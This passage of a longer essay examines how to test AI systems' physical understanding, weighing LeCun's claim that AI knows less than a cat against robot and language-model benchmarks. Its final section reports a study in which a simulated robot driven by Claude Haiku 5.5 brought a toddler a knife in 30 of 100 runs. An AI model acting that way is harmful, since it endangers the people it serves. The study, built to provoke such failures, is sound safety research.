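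The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes similar points in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a 2025 lecture. Her six principles include controlling for other explanations, varying the test, studying errors, and separating what a system can do from what the test lets it show. She also refers readers to work by Rane and colleagues, who apply principles from animal research to language models. Their case study is transitive inference, such as working out that A is bigger than C because A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C.

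One of Mitchell's examples shows how easily a careful experiment can include an unintended cue. In 2007, researchers reported that babies preferred a puppet that helped another up a hill to one that pushed it down. Other researchers noticed that the climbing puppet bounced when it reached the top. When they moved the bounce to the other scene, the babies preferred the puppet that pushed the climber down. The first team disputed this, but a later study in 37 laboratories found no preference for the helper.

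These ideas apply well to the language models' poor scores on the harder levels in 2024. The models had been trained on far more text about physics than any child has read, but they had no practice at steering the player. The children had tutorial rounds and then 40 tasks in a row, while the models started each task afresh. The organisers had published the tasks years earlier, so the models' training text could have included descriptions of them. That would be a serious problem if the models had done well, but it can't explain why they did badly.

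Motivation is easier to assess in the models than in cats. A cat that ignores a string may not be hungry, whereas the models had instructions to collect the food as quickly as possible. This doesn't guarantee that they pursued the goal sensibly, but the records of their scripts and written reasoning would show whether they tried.

The models could have passed some tasks just by following colour, since the prompt told them that green and yellow balls were rewards. The contest's colour-following program passed more than half of the introductory tasks, so the models' successes on the first two levels are not evidence that they understood much about objects. Researchers could test whether the models rely on colour by adding green balls that are worth nothing, or by putting the food behind glass.

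The controls are the biggest problem. The models got no pictures while a script was running, so a model that turned all the way round could miss food it had turned past. They also had at most 30 scripts per task. The prompt advised them against turning less than 25 degrees, so a model 12 degrees off target had to turn too far and then back. From 20 units away, a 12-degree error makes the player miss the food by about four units. Mecattaf and colleagues often saw models line up with the food and narrowly miss it. They accept that steering may have been harder than the reasoning some tasks were meant to test.

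Giving children the models' controls would test this directly. They would type each move, wait for a single still picture and stop after 30 scripts. If they could still get round barriers and use the blocks, the models' failures would be much stronger evidence that the models lacked physical understanding. If the children's scores also fell to nearly zero, the original comparison would mainly have measured the ability to steer.

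## Robots at work and the claim that AI knows less than a cat

In the virtual arena, poor steering could hide a player's knowledge of objects. Poor control of its body can hide a robot's knowledge in the same way, and a robot can also fall over or drop things. Yann LeCun nevertheless uses robots as his main evidence that AI knows less about the physical world than a cat does. LeCun ran Meta's AI laboratory for 12 years and then founded AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion to build world models. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he told a Paris conference in 2026 that there are no domestic robots, and that no machine can do what a ten-year-old or even a house cat can.

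LeCun's explanation is that language models learn about the world only through text, or through images that software has converted into tokens (the small units, roughly words, that such a model processes). He thinks this leaves out most of how physical things behave. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) describes a lecture in which he called current systems "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". He says they need a world model so that they can predict the results of their actions before acting.

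A world model doesn't have to predict everything. In an interview with Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, LeCun gives the example of a pen balanced on a hand. People can predict that it will fall but not in which direction. A program that has to predict every pixel wastes computation on the direction, so LeCun's designs, including V-JEPA, predict a summary of the scene instead.

### Counting bytes

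LeCun supports his argument with a calculation. He tells Gamble that the optic nerve carries about one byte per second in each fibre, and that each eye has about a million fibres, which makes two megabytes a second for both eyes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours:

16,000 × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 million megabytes = 115 terabytes.

IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives LeCun's figures for the training text as 20 to 30 trillion tokens at three bytes each. That comes to 60 to 90 terabytes, which he rounds to 100. He says this is nearly all the public text on the internet.

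The multiplication is right, but the inputs are rough estimates. If each fibre carried half a byte per second, the child would have taken in 58 terabytes, slightly less than the model did. The calculation still supports the weaker claim that the two amounts are similar.

If the child and the model have received about the same amount of data, the amount can't explain why only the child knows how to put a cup down. The explanation must lie in what the data contain, or in the learner. A camera that filmed a closed door for four years at two megabytes a second would collect about 250 terabytes and record almost nothing about physics. LeCun accepts that video is redundant but replies that it still contains a lot of information about how the world works, which may be true but can't be shown by counting bytes.

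Text can also convey a physical rule in very little data. The sentence "Pulling a string moves only what is tied to it" takes up fewer than 50 bytes, but the cats that chose at random between two strings gave no sign of having learned this rule from everything they had seen.

The calculation does not work well for cats. A cat awake for ten hours a day and taking in data at the human rate would receive about 26 terabytes in its first year, less than half the low estimate for text. If it already knows more about the physical world than a language model does, the reason must be something other than the amount of data, such as inherited abilities or the experience of moving around and touching things. Touch matters for children too, since a child born blind receives none of the 115 terabytes of visual data and still learns that cups fall.

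LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. Even if he is right, this may have little bearing on the leading models of 2026, which also learn from images and, in some cases, probably from robots.

### What the cat comparison combines

A cat that jumps onto a crowded shelf and lands between the glasses shows bodily skill. If it pushes a glass and watches the floor, it may be predicting the fall. Understanding why a mechanism works is a third ability, and cats showed no evidence of it in the string experiments.

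A machine could have bodily skill, the ability to predict physical events, or an understanding of mechanisms without having the other two. LeCun's claim that AI knows less than a cat is strongest for bodily skill, where no general-purpose robot comes close to a cat. The evidence on prediction is mixed. V-JEPA's surprise-based scores were high on an easy test and poor on a harder one, where language models have since done better. Cats are a low standard for understanding mechanisms.

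Loading a dishwasher takes several abilities at once, and a serious weakness in any of them is enough to make a robot fail. The lack of home robots therefore doesn't show which ability is missing. An engineer with both arms in plaster couldn't load a dishwasher, even though she understands how to do it.

### Moving an arm by prediction

In 2025, Meta tested LeCun's proposal directly with V-JEPA 2. After the usual training on video, researchers used fewer than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings to train an additional component to predict how a given movement changes the scene. The program plans arm movements much as AVJ-WM planned routes through simulated houses, using a picture of the desired result as its goal. After each movement, it takes a new picture and plans again.

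The program controlled robot arms that picked up and moved objects in two laboratories that had supplied none of its training recordings. It received no reward and had not practiced the task, so this is closer to one-shot inference than anything a reinforcement learning program does by repeating rewarded actions.

However, the researchers also supplied pictures of intermediate stages for picking up and placing an object. They had already solved the means-end part of the problem, which is working out that the robot must grasp the cup before carrying it. A string-pulling task would test whether the program could solve that part itself. The goal picture would show a toy next to the arm, and the starting scene would contain two strings, only one of them tied to the toy. A program that predicts the effect of pulling each string should choose the tied one without an intermediate picture.

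### Car parts and trousers

A different design, the vision-language-action model, now controls most of the best robot hands. It takes camera images and an instruction and produces movements directly, usually after training on recordings of people operating the robot by remote control. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's most capable model of this type on 10 November.

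Its best-known result comes from car factories. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that Apollo 2 humanoid robots on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany succeeded 96 per cent of the time at picking up loose metal brackets and placing them in the right containers. One model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

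The trial was a proof of concept, and 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, their duration or the speed of the line. If the success rate refers to single brackets, and errors are independent, a container that needs ten brackets would have all ten right only about two times in three.

No cat could do this job, but it requires little knowledge of mechanisms. The laboratory tests that 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) lists are more varied:

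| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Taking down a hanging mug | 29% | 75% |
| Untying a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hanging up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Brushing rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Folding trousers | 0% | 40% |

Two of these tasks are tool use by the standard definition. The robot always succeeded with the tongs but failed about half the time at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The two tools are about equally easy to understand, but sweeping requires controlling loose rubbish that the robot is not holding, so the gap probably reflects skill rather than understanding. We can't tell from the table what the robot would do with a tool it had never used. Replacing the tongs with two wooden spoons would be a simple way to find out.

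### A language model drives a humanoid

General language models have also begun to control robots. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had nine of them control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

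OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 61 successes in 100 episodes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 43. The results differed greatly between tasks:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Walking to a goal | Every model got there every time |
| Playing a tune on a toy piano, adding on an abacus, fitting a part onto a conveyor cart | GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time |
| Putting a dish in a dishwasher | Five dishes in the rack after 90 episodes by all the models |
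| Putting laundry in a washing machine | Not one item in the machine at the end of any episode |

The other four tasks were making a chess move, lifting a box onto a shelf, pouring water through a coffee dripper and watering plants. If every walk counted as a full success, GPT-6.2 Astra must have succeeded in 16 to 21 of its 40 episodes on these tasks.

The difficulty of the mechanism doesn't explain the failures. Loading a washing machine only requires putting clothes through an opening, and a model that can add on an abacus can presumably identify where the clothes should go. But clothes are limp and change shape when handled. The models may have lacked the skill to hold them, or they may have been unable to predict how a shirt would hang. An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by pausing the simulation just before the robot lets go and having the model choose the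 picture that shows where the shirt will land.

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways for language models to operate the same kinds of robot, and shows that the models' performance depends heavily on the controls. When a model had to direct each movement of a robot arm's hand, it completed kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove between 0 and 5.5 per cent of the time. The models did far better when they could supervise a vision-language-action model already trained to move the arm, although their knowledge of plates and stoves was the same in both cases.

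Speed is another obstacle. Berman and colleagues estimate that keeping a legged robot balanced takes about 83 commands a second, but the language models produced only one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. The researchers therefore paused the simulator while the models generated each command, whereas a cat must control its jump in real time.

Berman and colleagues found that newer language models had become better at recognising when a movement that the robot model proposed would fail. Supervision by these models still made the robot somewhat worse at tasks it could do alone, but the strongest models helped with tasks it could not do alone. The models' predictions are far from reliable, but these results contradict LeCun's statement to Gamble that language models are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions.

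The newer models also improved mostly at learning from mistakes. In a pinball-like game that Berman and colleagues invented for the study, and in balancing a pendulum, successive Claude models did about equally well on their first attempts, but the later models improved more with further tries. Claude Mythos Preview was an exception, as it often balanced the pendulum well on its first attempt. A single score after several attempts would not have shown whether a model started out better or learned more from its mistakes.

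In a third test, a model could recognise and lift an object but needed a hint about where to hold it. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that four leading language models beat a specialised robot program at following instructions and understanding space, but did worse at jobs such as opening doors and pouring. In one trial, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. After someone added a hint to grip the handles, it lifted the pot steadily with both hands.

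In the first failure, the model evidently had the skill to lift the pot, and any recent language model can explain what handles are for. It failed to use that knowledge until someone brought it up, much as Köhler's chimpanzee Tschego at first ignored the sticks behind her. 新智元 instead attributes the failure to a lack of physical common sense.

### New homes and familiar locks

LeCun's claim about domestic robots concerns both products and abilities. Rivière and Denain (2026) examined the abilities in *Where Autonomy Works*, a February review for the research group Epoch AI. They found that robots running models from the company Physical Intelligence could fold laundry and tidy up in homes they had never entered, with objects they had never handled. Robots had essentially not been tested under these conditions on the other household jobs in the review, such as cooking and watering plants.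 They were typically three to ten times slower than people.

When a robot enters a new home, objects look different and are in different places, but drawers still open the same way. Success there shows that the robot has not merely memorised one kitchen. A transfer test for causal understanding would also change how something works, for example by using a drawer that opens only after someone releases a catch.

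In one demonstration in the review, a Physical Intelligence robot put a key into a lock and turned it, which takes great precision. But the robot turned the key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests to Rivière and Denain that it had trained on those particular locks. Rotating the lock by a quarter turn would show whether the robot fits the key to the keyhole or repeats a movement that has worked before.

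There is even less evidence on robots using unfamiliar tools. Rivière and Denain describe robots' use of tools in furniture assembly as unproven. In the closest demonstration they found, a robot held the planks of a simple shelf in place while a person drove all the screws.

### Whether the gap is closing

Supporters of robot models that learn from demonstrations can point out that people have often underestimated these models. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of household challenges says he expected turning a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of touch. Robots did both with cameras alone, after people had guided them through each task hundreds of times. Similar guidance works very well for these robots even though a cat learned nothing when Thorndike pressed a latch with its paw, but it also shows the robots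 the solution.

Gamble sees two limits to this approach. Collecting demonstrations requires robots and skilled operators, and what a model learns from them tends not to transfer to robots with different bodies. A world model could learn from ordinary video how objects fall and liquids flow, which is the same for every robot. Gemini Robotics 2.5 weakens the second objection somewhat, since it can control both a five-fingered hand and a two-fingered gripper.

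The case for language models rests on how quickly they have improved recently. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many robot benchmarks into one index, on which GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 now rank first and second, ahead of every model built for robots. On the five benchmarks that Playground has followed longest, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 25 to 43 per cent between August and November.

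On the hardest tasks with real robots, the best language model still completes only one in ten, and each success takes about 30 minutes and costs $115. Playground calculates that the success rate would reach nine in ten within a year at the pace of progress since September, but only about one in four at the pace of the past two years. The faster projection depends heavily on two models released eight days apart. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay predicting that language models will soon be able to operate almost any robot, also lists delay and reliability as remaining limits.

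Playground reports that, across 21 language models, those better at writing computer code also tend to be better at controlling robots, with a rank correlation of 0.81. LeCun accepts that language models are good at code, because coding consists of manipulating symbols. A model that controls a robot by writing code can therefore apply that skill in a field where he expects language models to fail.

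GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 control robots much better than their coding scores predict. Playground believes that their makers trained them specifically to control robots. If so, their success is consistent with LeCun's view that text alone is not enough, but it counts against his stronger view that language models are a dead end, since a company can apparently start with one and add what is missing.

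The best recent support for LeCun's claim comes from *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026). It tested five Claude models on the same everyday situations, first as written descriptions and then in a simulation where the models controlled a robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written version. In the simulation, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs.

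Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the situations to provoke failures, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary use. They attribute much of the bad behaviour to the models' failure to understand their surroundings. A model may deliver a knife because it mistakes it for a spoon, which is a perceptual error, or it may identify the knife correctly but fail to use that information when choosing what to do. Asking the model to name the object in the robot's hand before the robot sets off would distinguish the two failures.
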